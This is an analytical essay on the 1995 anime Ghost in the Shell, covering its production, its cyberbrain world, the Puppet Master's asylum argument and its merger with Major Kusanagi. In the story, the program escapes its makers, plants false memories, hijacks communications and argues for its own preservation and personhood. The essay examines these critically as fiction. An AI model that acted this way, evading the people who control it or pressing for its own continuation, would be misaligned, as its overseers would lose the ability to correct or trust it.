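# Ghost in the Shell (1995) and the Puppet Master's claim to personhood

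## The film and the world it is set in

*Ghost in the Shell* is a 1995 Japanese animated science-fiction film directed by Mamoru Oshii. Kazunori Itō adapted the screenplay from Masamune Shirow's manga. The film follows Major Motoko Kusanagi, a police officer whose body is manufactured except for her brain, as she hunts a hacker known as the Puppet Master. The hacker turns out to be a computer program that claims it is alive and that the state owes it protection. The strength of its case depends partly on general questions about minds and persons, and partly on the rules of the film's world, which differ from ours in ways that help its case.

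### How the film came about

Shirow's manga ran in a magazine of the Tokyo publisher Kodansha in 1989 and 1990. Its English title, which Shirow chose before the Japanese one, honours Arthur Koestler's *The Ghost in the Machine* (1967), according to Professor Latinx's *Ghost in the Shell*, a University of Texas page on the comic. In Kodansha's *Original author Shirow Masamune talks about “Ghost in the Shell” #01*, a 2023 interview, Shirow traced the framework of his fictional universe to the Game of Life, a 1970 computer game in which patterns of cells spread and die out on a grid under fixed rules, without a player. He said the manga was about people who gain new functions through implants in the head, up to the first person to carry a working artificial intelligence in their nervous system.

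Bandai Visual, a Japanese video company, telephoned Oshii about six months after he finished the thriller *Patlabor 2* (1993) and offered him the job of directing the film, as he recalled in Carl Gustav-Horn's *Director's Dreamscape*, a profile and interview in the American magazine *Animerica* in February 1996. He already knew and liked the manga, and it suited a theme he had been working on in the Patlabor films, which he described as "How humanity will change as it deals with new technology." According to the newsletter Animation Obsessive, he also saw potential in the technology and enjoyed having a free hand. Shirow told him to do as he wanted and took no further part, so the film's departures from the manga are the film-makers' own.

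Oshii wrote the plot himself in about a month, because he knew the script would arrive at the last minute. He told Asahara (2024), in *Mamoru Oshii’s Drive to Increase Information and Immersion*, that he reread the manga some twenty times and copied out every line he could use. Production took less than ten months. Production I.G animated the film, and Kodansha, Bandai Visual and the British distributor Manga Entertainment co-produced it. The Japanese videotape box put the budget at 600 million yen, but the producer Shigeru Watanabe later gave a figure of 330 million. Geek Culture's *Ghost in the Shell’s Producer Reveals Original 1995 Budget* suggests that the higher number may include costs such as advertising. The film opened in Japan on 18 November 1995, in Britain that December and in the United States the following March.

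### Shells, cyberbrains and ghosts

The opening caption places the story in the "near future" without naming a year. The Criterion Channel's synopsis sets it in 2029, the year the manga begins. The setting is Newport City, a fictional Japanese port.

People in this world can replace any part of the body, or all of it, with manufactured parts. The body, whatever its material, is the shell. Kusanagi's whole body is manufactured, while her colleague Togusa, a family man from the ordinary police, has only a slight brain augmentation. She recruited him for this difference, because a unit whose members all react alike is predictable. In the English dub, transcribed in Scraps from the Loft's *Ghost in the Shell (1995)*, she tells him, "Overspecialize and you breed in weakness." *Mamoru Oshii's Exploration of the Potentialities of Consciousness* (Lozano-Méndez, 2015) quotes a different translation,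 "Overspecialisation leads to death".

Everybody treats Kusanagi as a person, but her employer owns her body. One night on a boat, she and her partner Batou discuss the conditions that come with their manufactured bodies. Their implants clear alcohol in seconds, but neither of them can survive without regular expert maintenance. If they resign, they must hand back their bodies and their augmented brains, and in the dub's wording, "There wouldn't be much left after that".

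A cyberbrain is a brain encased in machinery, or extended by it, so that it can connect directly to computer networks. Officers with cyberbrains talk to one another across the city without moving their lips or carrying a device. For closer contact, they run a cable between the backs of their necks and "dive" into the other mind. In Kodansha's *Original author Shirow Masamune talks about “Ghost in the Shell” #02* (2023), Shirow says he drew cables because readers at the time had trouble grasping a wireless connection. In a deep enough dive, one person can see through another's eyes. When Kusanagi finally connects to the Puppet Master, the picture turns green and then bulges as if through a fisheye lens, and her own profile comes into view. In Fujita's *Mamoru Oshii and the Primacy of the Fictional World* (2026), the animation researcher Ryūsuke Hikawa points out that the audience is now seeing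 from the Puppet Master's position.

Because cyberbrains can open connections, they are vulnerable to ghost-hacking, in which someone breaks into a person's cyberbrain to control them or plant false memories. Protective programs called barriers slow the attacker down. When a hacker gets into the brain of the foreign minister's interpreter through a data line, technicians estimate that they have about two hours before he breaks through the barriers.

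The worst-hit victim on screen is a rubbish collector. He thinks he is hacking into his wife's mind to find out why she wants a divorce, using software from a sympathetic stranger he met in a bar. After his arrest, the police tell him that he has no wife or daughter, that he has lived alone in the same flat for over ten years, and that somebody invented the family to use him against government officials. He remembers his little girl smiling in a photograph, but she is not in it. Technicians cannot fully restore his original memories. The man who gave him the software is a petty criminal whose identity is equally false, including the name he gives the police. The scene shows that people with cyberbrains cannot establish who they are from memory alone. This is also a problem for the Puppet Master, which later rests much of its case for personhood on memory.

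In the film, a change of body leaves intact a person's "ghost", the consciousness, memory and identity that make a being count as a person. No character states this as a rule, but they act on it. Kusanagi commands men and has friends, and no one thinks she has less right to do so because her limbs are artificial. Kusanagi herself has doubts, and in a conversation with Batou she wonders whether she died long ago, or whether there was ever a real "me" at all. Batou answers that she has human brain cells in her skull and that other people treat her as human. She replies that this treatment is the only thing that makes her feel human, since nobody has seen their own brain. Then she asks, in the dub, "What if a cyber brain could possibly generate its own ghost?"

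Batou's answer combines several tests. They have agreed for everyone he has met so far, since any being with a ghost also had some human brain tissue and was treated accordingly. Kusanagi's question matters only if the tests can give different results, and by this point in the film they have. An unauthorised body from the factory of Megatech, the firm that also made hers, contains no human brain cells, yet instruments detect signs of a ghost in its backup brain. The trace resembles what technicians see when someone copies a real ghost, but without the degradation that copying usually causes.

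The ghost-line reading gives the Puppet Master an advantage that no machine outside the film has, since philosophers have no agreed method for detecting a mind from the outside. Section 9's staff treat the reading as provisional until somebody dives in to check, and a ghost-line may be evidence of a ghost without being the ghost itself. Still, the officials who later dismiss the Puppet Master do so despite a measurement that supports its claim.

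### The plot

Two rival agencies drive the story. Section 9 belongs to the Ministry of Home Affairs and deals with cybercrime and terrorism. Aramaki is its chief, and Kusanagi serves under him. Section 6, led by Nakamura, belongs to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

The film opens with the killing of a foreign diplomat who is preparing to take a programmer named Daita out of the country. The diplomat holds a signed statement in which Daita asks for political asylum. Daita is trying to explain Project 2501, which he is not convinced is a bug. Section 6 can only deport the diplomat, but moments later Kusanagi, wearing camouflage that makes her almost invisible, shoots him.

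The hacker next attacks the interpreter, on the eve of secret talks with the Gavel Republic. Gavel's new government wants aid from Japan, while its deposed leader, Colonel Maless, wants asylum there. The foreign minister has already told Aramaki that he would like to deport Maless but needs an acceptable reason. Section 9 traces the hacker's calls to a rubbish truck and catches the two men with false memories, but finds no further leads.

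Then Megatech's machinery assembles a female body that nobody ordered. It walks out of the factory and onto a highway, where a truck hits it. Nakamura arrives with an American scientist, Dr Willis, to collect the remains while Section 9 is still examining them. He claims that the Puppet Master was a human hacker, that Section 6 lured him into this body, and that his original body is dead. The damaged body then switches itself on, denies ever having had another body, and demands political asylum as a sentient life-form. Camouflaged men from Section 6 attack the building and carry the body off. Togusa has already noticed that the visitors' car registered as too heavy on the garage sensors, so he is ready for them and puts a tracker on the getaway car.

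Kusanagi follows the body to an abandoned building in a flooded part of the city, where a robotic tank guards it. She tells Batou she will not wait for help because Aramaki now knows what the Puppet Master is and will only bargain with it, so she may never get another chance to dive. She tears her own body apart trying to open the tank's hatch, and Batou arrives with a heavy gun in time to save her. He connects her to the Puppet Master, which proposes that they merge, and they do so while Section 6's snipers take aim. The snipers destroy the Puppet Master's shell, and Batou loses an arm shielding Kusanagi's head.

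She wakes in Batou's safe house in a child's body, the only one he could find on the black market. The government has passed the affair off as a terrorist incident, the foreign minister has resigned, and Nakamura is under questioning. The being in the child's body tells Batou that it is no longer the Major or the Puppet Master. Then it leaves and looks out over the city.

### What Project 2501 was for

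During the chase, Ishikawa, Section 9's network specialist, works out the Puppet Master's origin. Nakamura had said Willis's team was set up to catch the Puppet Master, but Ishikawa finds that the project began a year before anyone had heard of the hacker, that Willis is a leading researcher in artificial intelligence, and that the main programmer was Daita. He infers that the Puppet Master was the Foreign Ministry's own tool and that the ministry lost control of it. This also explains the attack on the interpreter, which gave the minister his pretext for deporting Maless.

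The program confirms the outline once Kusanagi connects to it. The dub describes its work as "industrial espionage and intelligence manipulation", which included planting programs in chosen ghosts to benefit certain organisations and individuals. The crimes Section 9 has been investigating were, at least at first, the program's assigned work. Somewhere in the networks it became aware of its own existence. Its programmers took this for a fault and tried to isolate the program in a body.

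Nakamura's claim that Section 6 lured the program into the shell is half true. The program says it entered the shell because it could not get past Section 6's barriers, but that it chose to try to stay with Section 9. Nakamura's side cannot explain that choice, and one of them jokes that the program must have a girlfriend there.

By then two other people in the story have sought asylum, Daita and Maless, and in neither case has an official asked whether the applicant deserves it. The government stops Daita because he knows too much, and it wants Maless gone because he is in the way of a treaty. The Puppet Master is applying to a state that treats asylum as a matter of convenience. (The designation is 2501 throughout the dialogue; the critic Carl Silvio's article on the film misprints it as 2051.)

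### From manga to film

Most of this plot already appears in Shirow's manga. Lozano-Méndez judges that the two versions differ more in mood and focus than in events, and that these differences may distinguish Oshii's world more than any change to the story. The manga is a police series in which the Puppet Master is one of several storylines. SF Encyclopedia's *Shirow Masamune* describes it as following the unit's cases and its quarrels with rival ministries. Frederik Schodt, in *Masamune Shirow*, calls Shirow's approach information-dense and tongue-in-cheek, and Shirow adds footnotes on subjects from hacking to religion. Oshii kept the Puppet Master storyline and told it at a slower pace.

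The film also leaves out the manga's Fuchikoma, small talking robots that work alongside the officers. Shirow told Kodansha that they were the easiest characters to write, because they seemed to act on their own. A reader of the manga therefore meets the Puppet Master in a world where people already work with chatty, wilful machines. In the film it is the only machine that speaks for itself, so its demand is much more of a shock.

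Kusanagi changed the most between the manga and the film. Shirow draws her as young and doll-like, and she clowns and disobeys. Oxley (2021), in *Ghost in the Shell*, notes that the manga sexualises her while also making her a strong leader. Oshii found that her doll's face clashed with the realistic middle-aged men around her, so the film gives her broader shoulders, more muscle and an older, more natural face. It also removes most of her expressions. Oshii described her to Asahara as human but not fully human, and said that cyborgs were "the most fascinating way to express what humanity is".

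The last large change is how the two meet. In the manga, Section 9 destroys the Puppet Master's robot host and believes the matter closed, until Kusanagi discovers the program inside her own mind. In the film, Oshii lays them side by side on the floor of a ruined building, in broken bodies from the same manufacturer, connected by a cable. Kusanagi has by then spent an hour wondering aloud, her face barely moving, whether she is real, while the Puppet Master has no such doubts about itself.

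## The Puppet Master's argument for asylum

The Puppet Master puts its case to the authorities only once, in a laboratory at Section 9, and nobody ever rules on it.

### The scene

Wael Khairy (2025), writing for RogerEbert.com, describes the wrecked shell hanging in mid-air, with wires like veins and the skin of its chest torn open. After Nakamura finishes his story about a human hacker, Aramaki remarks that this makes one more unidentified corpse. The shell then says that there is no corpse to find because it has never had a body.

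The technicians' external controls are off, and the shell is running on its own power. The Puppet Master says that it is acting of its own free will. It then says, in the dub's wording, "As a sentient lifeform, I hereby demand political asylum."

Aramaki asks whether the demand for asylum is a joke. Nakamura calls it ridiculous, since the Puppet Master is merely programmed for self-preservation. This contradicts his own story that the Puppet Master was a human being until Section 6 killed him, but nobody in the room points this out. The Puppet Master replies that DNA is arguably "nothing more than a program designed to preserve itself". It says that species use genes as their memory, and that a man is an individual only because of his own memory. It argues that computers have now given rise to a new system of memory and thought, parallel to the human one, and that people have underestimated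 what that means.

Nakamura says that none of this proves the Puppet Master is alive or thinking. The Puppet Master asks him to prove his own existence, when neither science nor philosophy can explain what life is. One of the officials then objects that even if it has a ghost, the state does not offer freedom to criminals. It answers that a body has made it capable of dying, but that luckily this country has no death sentence (the real Japan had one in 1995). Last, someone asks whether it is an artificial intelligence, a line IMDb's quotations page attributes to Aramaki. It says no, gives its code name, and calls itself a living, thinking entity from the sea of information. Section 6's hidden men then open fire.

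### The argument laid out

With the unspoken steps filled in, the dub's version of the argument runs like this:

1. Nakamura assumes that a program for preserving itself cannot be alive.
2. Human DNA is also a program for preserving itself, and humans are alive.
3. So a program for preserving itself can be alive.
4. Memory is what makes a human being an individual.
5. Computers have produced a second system of memory and thought, parallel to the human one.
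6. The Puppet Master comes out of that system and has memories and thoughts of its own. (Unspoken.)
7. So it is a living, thinking individual, as a human being is.
8. A state should protect a living, thinking individual whose makers want to lock it up. (Unspoken.)
9. So the state should give the Puppet Master asylum.

In the Japanese original, the program claims less than it does in the dub. Kishida (岸田, 2014), in *『攻殻機動隊』のドラマツルギー*, a study of the film's dramatic structure, quotes the lines from a 1995 Kodansha book that retells the film in comic form. The program asks for asylum only "as a life-form", so "sentient" is the dub's addition. Step 5 is also missing. Instead, the program says people should have thought harder about what it meant when computers let them store memory outside themselves. The English subtitles match the Japanese here, as quoted in The Vault Publication's *A Philosophical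 Analysis of Ghost in the Shell 1995* (2015), though that article mistakenly attributes the lines to Batou and Kusanagi. The dub's argument is better because it adds a premise, whereas the Japanese remark about storage does not imply that the storage thinks.

### DNA, life and proof

The Puppet Master's reply about DNA refutes Nakamura's objection. The objection depends on a general rule that nothing can be alive if it merely runs a program for preserving itself, and one counterexample is enough to refute that rule. But this falls far short of proving the Puppet Master's own claim. A computer worm that copies itself from machine to machine also preserves itself, and hardly anyone thinks the Ministry of Home Affairs has any obligation to it.

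The Puppet Master's comparison of its code to DNA is also slightly flawed. Kishida draws on Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976), which describes organisms as survival machines that DNA builds for itself. On that view a person is what the DNA builds, and nobody would grant asylum to a genome alone. The Puppet Master would do better to argue that its code relates to it as Nakamura's DNA relates to him, so calling it "merely" a program is as silly as calling him merely his genes. That is a fair reply, but it assumes that the Puppet Master is more than its code, which is the point in dispute.

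Life, consciousness and personhood are different claims, so even a good argument that the program is alive may not show that it is conscious or a person. Grass is alive and, as far as anyone knows, feels nothing. A cow can suffer, but the law still lets a farmer own it. A company is a legal person without being alive or feeling anything. *The Monstrous Posthuman* (Bobaru, 2026), an article on law and artificial beings, describes this status as a legal fiction, a falsehood that lawyers accept because it is useful. Consciousness would help the Puppet Master's case most, because a being that can suffer has something to lose, but the speech hardly mentions it. Even the claim to life weakens later, when the program admits to Kusanagi that it is incomplete because it can neither reproduce nor die.

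The Puppet Master's answer to the demand for proof is weaker than it sounds. Nakamura cannot prove that he has a mind, but people give one another the benefit of the doubt because they have similar brains and grew up in similar ways. The Puppet Master has no brain cells and no childhood. If nobody can say what life is, the Puppet Master also has no grounds for being so sure that it qualifies. The subtitled line, "It is impossible to prove such a thing," is more direct about this than the dubbed one.

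The Puppet Master is also an unreliable witness. Section 6 built it to manipulate people, and it has repeatedly planted false beliefs in them. It would make the same speech whether it was sincere or had worked out that sounding like a refugee was the best way to get past Section 6, so the speech alone can't show which is true.

The Puppet Master's actions are better evidence for its claim. It has accepted a body that can be shot, and it has chosen to stay with Section 9, against its makers' interests. One of Section 6's men privately admits that he can't see why it would run there, so Section 6 probably didn't script the scene. Lozano-Méndez thinks the program meant to ask Section 9 for asylum all along, but planning to seek asylum doesn't weaken a refugee's case. All this suggests that the Puppet Master has goals that nobody gave it. It doesn't show that the Puppet Master feels anything,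 since a chess program will also sacrifice a queen to win.

### The man with the invented daughter

The argument also relies on memory, which the film has already shown to be unreliable. The police call the rubbish collector's invented family a "simulated experience". When they ask him his daughter's name and age, and where he met his wife, he doesn't answer. Ishikawa warns him that traces of the false memory may remain.

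If memory is what makes a man an individual, then the hacker who rewrote this man's memory replaced him with someone else, or with nobody. The critic Toshiya Ueno comes close to saying so in an essay published by YIDFF, the Yamagata documentary film festival in Japan. He calls the hacker's victims "puppets without ghosts", with an illusory memory and identity. But Ishikawa still treats the man as a person. He says he is sorry and talks about "your original memory", as if the man had owned it and lost it. The man was a person before the hack and is a person after it, so his personhood cannot depend on those particular memories.

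In the 1690s, John Locke appealed to memory to explain what makes someone the same person as yesterday. The Puppet Master conflates that question with the separate one of whether someone is a person at all.

The Japanese line offers a reply to this case that is lost in the dub, which is roughly that people live by memory even if it is another word for illusion. The rubbish collector broke the law for a little girl who was never born. Since a false memory can matter enormously to the person who has it, the Puppet Master need not show that its own memories are accurate, but it does need to show that they matter to someone. Wiping the rubbish collector's memory was a misfortune for him, while wiping a hard disk full of records is no misfortune for the disk. The Puppet Master's argument depends on this difference but doesn't explain it.

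Kishida argues that once memory is stored on a phone or a memory stick, anyone with the right hardware can use it, so it no longer belongs to one person. This is another difficulty for the Puppet Master, which bases its individuality on memory, because its own memory is as easy to copy as any other file. Kishida instead looks for individuality in unstable human feelings, which a memory stick lacks, and guesses that the Puppet Master really wanted those feelings.

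Khairy takes the words about a new system of memory as a reference to the rubbish collector. If he is right, the speech is uncomfortably close to a confession, because the Puppet Master was behind the man's invented family. Nobody in the laboratory raises this objection, although it is stronger than any of Nakamura's. People do terrible things to each other, so the objection would not disprove the Puppet Master's personhood, but it would show that the program had not given others the respect it now wants for itself.

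### Whether the shell holds a ghost

Within the story, confirmation that the Puppet Master has a ghost would do more to settle its claim to personhood than its speech does. Commentators disagree about whether the shell has a ghost, and some contradict themselves. Ueno first writes that the program speaks through a body without a ghost, then that the program does have one in a sense, since it uses memory and culture to control systems and people. Endo (2009), in *An Examination of the Human Soul that Dwells within the Machine*, calls the Puppet Master a purely digital entity, then describes its ghost fusing with Kusanagi's. Kishida defines a ghost as something original that only humans have, but in the next paragraph interprets the undegraded trace in the shell as a ghost that exists with no human behind it.

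The film itself commits to less than any of them. Section 9 will not confirm the ghost-line until somebody dives in, though Dr Willis, for Section 6, recognises it as the Puppet Master's. Kusanagi plans to dive the next day, but the raid comes first. When she does connect, in the ruined building, no technician is there to take a reading. The trace is real, and by the rules of this world a ghost is its most likely source, but nobody confirms this. Oddly, the Puppet Master never mentions the trace, although it is the best evidence for its case and is in Section 9's own records. It argues instead from DNA and computing history.

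### "I am not an A.I."

Ueno's essay makes good sense of the Puppet Master's denial that it is an AI by reading the program as artificial life. Researchers in artificial life work from the bottom up, setting simple programs to copy themselves with small errors and waiting to see what develops, whereas builders of old-style AI work from the top down and write in the rules of reasoning. Drawing on the philosopher Manuel de Landa, Ueno says that artificial life research grew out of disappointment with AI, and that an experiment succeeds when it produces properties "unthought of by the designer".

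Project 2501 fits that description well. No one designed it to be aware of itself, and when it became so, its programmers took the change for a bug. The Japanese dialogue fits even better than the English, because in Japanese the program says it *arose* in the sea of information, while in the dub it says it was "created". The program's unplanned self-awareness is also a stronger answer to Nakamura than the one about DNA. He says it is only doing what its makers programmed it to do, but they are trying to get it back because it no longer does that.

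Ueno does not think this makes the Puppet Master a person. He grants that artificial life is very different from life in nature, and says the field was always more about simulating life than creating it. He then applies the same ideas to financial markets, which also organise themselves with nobody in charge. If a stock market can pass the test, passing it does not show that something is a person. Ueno ends up treating the Puppet Master as an allegory of information capitalism.

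### Asylum from whom?

A human making the Puppet Master's asylum claim might also have trouble qualifying. The 1951 Refugee Convention, which Japan joined in 1981, protects people who are outside their own country and cannot or will not rely on its protection because they have a well-founded fear of persecution. The persecution must be based on race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. Stateless people must be outside the country where they used to live. The convention excludes anyone who committed a serious non-political crime abroad before arriving.

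The Puppet Master's fear is well founded, as the snipers later show. Its lawyer could argue that Section 6 is pursuing it for what it knows about the government, and that this amounts to persecution for a political opinion. The rest of the claim is weaker. The Refugee Convention covers persons, and it requires a refugee to be outside their own country, but it is not obvious that the program has left one. The Foreign Ministry commissioned it and Section 9 belongs to the Ministry of Home Affairs, so it is asking Japan for protection from Japan. Nakamura's lie would make a better application than the truth, since in his version the Puppet Master is an American hacker in Japan whom Washington is helping to catch. The official who says that criminals get no freedom unintentionally raises something like the convention's exclusion clause. The police want the Puppet Master for stock manipulation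 and terrorism, among other things, but it was working for a ministry when the crimes began.

The Puppet Master needs something closer to witness protection, or a court order against the Foreign Ministry, than to asylum. Aramaki, the one official who might have helped, seems to see it this way and never considers the asylum request. After the raid he says he would have handed the Puppet Master over and only wanted a deposition, and soon afterwards he orders Kusanagi to destroy it if she cannot bring it back.

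Having a body at least gets the Puppet Master a hearing. *Soul and Body in Cyborg Anime*, an article from Aichi University in Japan, reads the scene as showing that the hacker exists only in the network and cannot claim its existence without the cyborg's body. The torso puts a program that was spread across the networks in one place, a government laboratory, where an official has to decide what to do with it. Lozano-Méndez says that the decision depends on whether people see the Puppet Master as their equal, and adds that if it is the more evolved form of life, humans may be no more fit to judge it than animals are to judge humans. But asylum officers do not rank applicants by ability, and an applicant's greater intelligence does not stop them from deciding the claim.

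Before the Puppet Master asks for asylum, a human programmer, Daita, does the same. At the start of the film a foreign diplomat says that his embassy has Daita's signed request, and that international law lets his country offer anyone protection and safe passage. (The International Court of Justice took a narrower view in 1950, when it held that Peru did not have to give safe passage to a politician sheltering in the Colombian embassy.) The Japanese side answers that taking "classified programmers" abroad endangers national security, as though Daita were equipment. The foreign minister later thanks Aramaki for his help with "that other political asylum situation". The programmer and his program are trying to escape the same agency, which wants them back for what they know. Everyone agrees that Daita is a person, but that does not protect him. Nakamura might therefore have taken the Puppet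 Master back even if it had won its argument in the laboratory.

In the manga, Section 9 in effect answers the request when it destroys the robot body, considers the case closed, and moves on to other work. Shirow's book consists of eleven consecutive stories, according to Fanbase Press' *The Ghost in the Shell and the Anxiety of the Machines*. Anime News Network's *Who Is The Real Motoko Kusanagi?* (2017) finds much of the Puppet Master's chapter intact in the film, but points out that the manga has a break between the bid for asylum and the merger, while the film goes directly from one to the other. In Oshii's film, a raid interrupts the hearing, and the request is still undecided when Kusanagi goes after the body.

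In *Law and the Machine*, a chapter on the manga, the legal scholar Thomas Giddens (2015) asks where the boundary between human and machine lies. He calls the question important for law but says his chapter fails to answer it. He reads the ghost as firming up a boundary that cyborg bodies have blurred, but he finds the self in the manga fluid. He ends by considering law as a way to bring certainty where the facts are uncertain. The film's officials use law this way. Nakamura arrives with the foreign minister's approval, Aramaki replies that the matter falls within Section 9's jurisdiction, and they are well into an argument over who gets the shell before either has asked what it is.

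### Claims like this in 2026

No real program could get even this far today. Bobaru finds that the law still overwhelmingly excludes artificial beings from legal personhood, and wants it to move slowly towards a standard based on vulnerability and dependence on others. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", but the aim was to settle who pays for the damage they do, and the Commission never proposed it. In 2024 Utah passed a law forbidding its public bodies to recognise an AI as a legal person. AI companies disagree about the moral question. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a research programme in *Exploring model welfare* (2025) on the grounds that its systems might have experiences that matter, now or in the future, and that no scientific consensus rules this out. Mustafa Suleyman,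 the head of Microsoft's AI division, argued in *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (2025) that there is no evidence of consciousness in current systems. He wants companies to avoid building AI that seems conscious, because he expects users to believe that it is and campaign for its rights.

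## The merger with Kusanagi and the feminist dispute over it

After the raid, the Puppet Master stops making requests of governments and, when Kusanagi connects to it in the ruined building, makes her a proposal instead. It tells her that it is alive but incomplete and needs her to supply what is missing.

### Copies and offspring

In the dub, the program calls itself an intelligent life-form because it is sentient and can recognise its own existence, but says it lacks two processes that all living organisms have, "reproducing and dying". Kusanagi objects that it can copy itself. It replies that a copy is only an identical image, so one virus could destroy the whole set. Cavendish bananas have the same weakness because they are propagated by cloning, and a single fungus now threatens plantations around the world. Living things protect themselves by varying, and the program thinks death is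 part of that process. In its account, cells wear out and renew themselves until the organism dies and its memories are lost. Only the genes remain, and the next generation is a little different.

This explains why the program should want variety, but not why it needs Kusanagi. Project 2501 could produce variation alone by copying itself with small errors, as bacteria and artificial-life programs do. A partner would add more variety, but then it should look for somebody very different, yet it tells Kusanagi that it chose her because they are so alike. Perhaps it means that they are alike in temperament and usefully different in substance, since she has a human brain, though it never says so.

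The program also sets the standard for life too high. Mules are alive, though almost always sterile. Kusanagi points out that she can't bear children either, and nobody in the film thinks this makes her less alive. In *Sex and the Single Cyborg*, Orbaugh (2002) suggests that Kusanagi still shares the program's worry, and that reproducing would prove she is more than an automaton.

The Puppet Master's wish to die is harder to reconcile with its remark in the laboratory that having a body had already made it mortal. If it could already be killed, it must want something else from Kusanagi, presumably a life that ends after it has left descendants. That would also explain how it can fear a virus and still want to die, since it would care more about its line continuing than about living forever.

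### The proposal

The program asks Kusanagi to merge completely with it into one new being. It says that both will change but neither has anything to lose. Kusanagi asks what will happen to her, what the point is when she cannot have children, and what happens if she dies. In the dub, it answers that she will bear their "varied offspring into the net", as humans pass on their genes, and that it too will then attain death. She says the program seems to be getting the better deal. It replies that she might understand better if she knew everything it could do, and a moment later Section 6's snipers find that somebody, most likely the program, has broken into their frequency.

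Kusanagi then asks for a guarantee that she can still be herself. The Puppet Master replies, "There isn't one," asks why she would want one, and tells her, "Your effort to remain what you are is what limits you."

This is a good line, but it contradicts the promise that she has nothing to lose, because she may not remain herself. The program argues that everything changes in a changing environment. That is true, and a woman of forty is very different from the girl she was at ten, but she changed in small steps and had some say in them. The merger takes moments, and nobody suggests that it can be undone.

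Kusanagi asks the Puppet Master again why it picked her. It says they are mirror images of each other's psyche, and compares the network it is connected to with the sun, which is too bright for humans to look at. They then merge, although she never says yes in the dub.

### What Kusanagi wants

The best evidence for Kusanagi's motives comes from the boat scene, well before she meets the Puppet Master. She has been diving in the harbour in a body that would sink if her floats failed. When Batou asks what it feels like, she says she feels fear, cold, loneliness and sometimes hope. She says of drifting back up to the surface, "I imagine I'm becoming someone else."

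Batou asks whether Kusanagi wants to leave Section 9. In the translation that Silvio (1999) quotes in *Refiguring the Radical Cyborg in Mamoru Oshii’s Ghost in the Shell*, officers who resign must hand back their shells "and the memories they hold", which is a harsher condition than the one in the dub. Batou repeats the point in the 2004 sequel, *Innocence*, saying that her entire memory was government property. Tong, in *Dis/Corporatization*, calls this indentured servitude.

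Kusanagi lists what makes her an individual, including her face, her voice, her memories and the data her cyberbrain can reach. In the Japanese dialogue, as translated in *For Now We See in a Mirror, Dimly* (Aida, 2022), she says that the information and networks she can reach both help produce her consciousness and confine it. The Puppet Master repeats this complaint when it tells her that staying as she is limits her.

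The Puppet Master may have been listening during the boat scene, which ends with a strange voice reciting a verse from the First Letter to the Corinthians about seeing a dim image in a mirror now and meeting face to face later. Batou asks Kusanagi if that was her. Aida attributes the voice to the Puppet Master, while *Soul and Body in Cyborg Anime* attributes it to Kusanagi's own ghost. The dub's last scene suggests that both are partly right, since the new being tells Batou that it spoke those words "in another voice" and can now say such things without help. The Puppet Master also tells Kusanagi that it knew of her long before it became notorious and has "invested so much time" in reaching her.

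### Consent and survival

Critics disagree about whether Kusanagi consents to the merger. Ueno and Tong write that she agrees, and Orbaugh calls the merger a result of individual desire and will. Aida says it happens before she has a chance to choose. The dub doesn't settle the matter, because Kusanagi questions the terms but neither accepts nor refuses them. She wrecked her body on a tank to reach the Puppet Master, but she did so to dive into it and find out what it was, before she had heard of any merger.

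The circumstances are also bad for giving consent, and they would not be acceptable for consent to surgery. Snipers have orders to destroy Kusanagi as well as the Puppet Master, so refusing might not save her life. The Puppet Master has taken over her voice. Batou has promised to disconnect her if she goes in too deep, but his monitor has lost the sound and he can't follow the conversation. The Puppet Master also admits that she does not understand what she would be getting.

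Worse, the Puppet Master, which planted the rubbish collector's false memories, could also have planted Kusanagi's wish to become someone else. Nothing in the film shows that it did, and her conditions of employment are reason enough to be restless, but she has no way to check. Tong reads her risky diving and her self-destruction on the tank as signs of trauma from living in a manufactured body. If Tong is right, she may be drawn to the merger as much by an urge to harm herself as by curiosity.

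Whether she survives is just as uncertain. In the dub, the new being says that it is neither the Major nor the Puppet Master. In Aida's blunter translation of the Japanese, it says that neither of them exists anymore. Taken literally, that line means that two people have died and a third has inherited their memories. Yet the new being remembers the night on the boat, teases Batou about his taste in furniture and suggests 2501 as their private password. Batou talks to it as he would to an old friend, though he asks whether the Puppet Master is still in there.

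The merged being's statement is also hard to reconcile with the asylum speech, in which the Puppet Master said that memory makes a man an individual. The new being apparently has both sets of memories. On that theory it should be both Kusanagi and the Puppet Master, or at least have a claim to be, but it says it is neither.

The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed imaginary fusions of this kind in his 1971 paper "Personal Identity". He argued that what matters in survival can come in degrees, so a person who fuses with another may partly survive, depending on how much of her character carries over. If he is right, Kusanagi's demand for a guarantee has no yes-or-no answer. The Puppet Master tells her not to mind, but it would have been more useful to tell her how much of her would remain. The audience can't judge how much remains either, because the film shows only one conversation and a look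 at the city after the merger.

The program failed to win recognition as a person in the laboratory. After the merger, it shares a human brain, and people in this world treat anyone with a human brain as a person. But the merger avoids the officials' objection without answering it, because they doubted that a program could be a person on its own.

### Haraway's cyborg

Feminist critics have argued about this ending since the 1990s, mostly in terms from Donna Haraway, an American theorist of science. In her 1985 essay "A Cyborg Manifesto", she described the cyborg as "a hybrid of machine and organism" and used it as an image for people who do not fit the old divisions between nature and technology or between male and female. She rejected the idea that a natural womanhood unites all women. The cyborg appealed to her because it has no natural state to return to and belongs to a "post-gender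 world". She also warned that the technology behind it could lead to much tighter control over people.

Orbaugh points out that Haraway's cyborg is an ideal relationship between women and technology, not a literal mixture of flesh and machine. A metal skeleton is therefore not enough to make Kusanagi an example, though she looks like an obvious one. Critics have to ask what the film does with her body, and they reach very different conclusions.

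### Silvio's two readings

Silvio first argues that the film is radical. Kusanagi is the hero, and her manufactured body lets her outfight Togusa, who becomes the sidekick. Silvio says that nothing directly shows she outranks Togusa, but she recruited him and gives him orders, so this part of his argument is stronger than he claims. She and Batou have exaggerated female and male bodies, but both stand for the same strength and aggression, so the difference hardly matters. Nakamura's side calls the Puppet Master "he" while the screen shows a naked female torso. Because Kusanagi's body is manufactured, she can exchange the one her employer owns for one from the black market, which Section 9 does not control.

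He then turns against this reading. The film repeatedly shows Kusanagi naked, but never the men. The plot justifies this by building her camouflage into her skin while the men wear theirs as clothing, but that difference was a creative choice. On the boat, she unzips her wetsuit with her back to the viewer while Batou stares. Silvio argues that shots like these turn a powerful woman back into something to look at.

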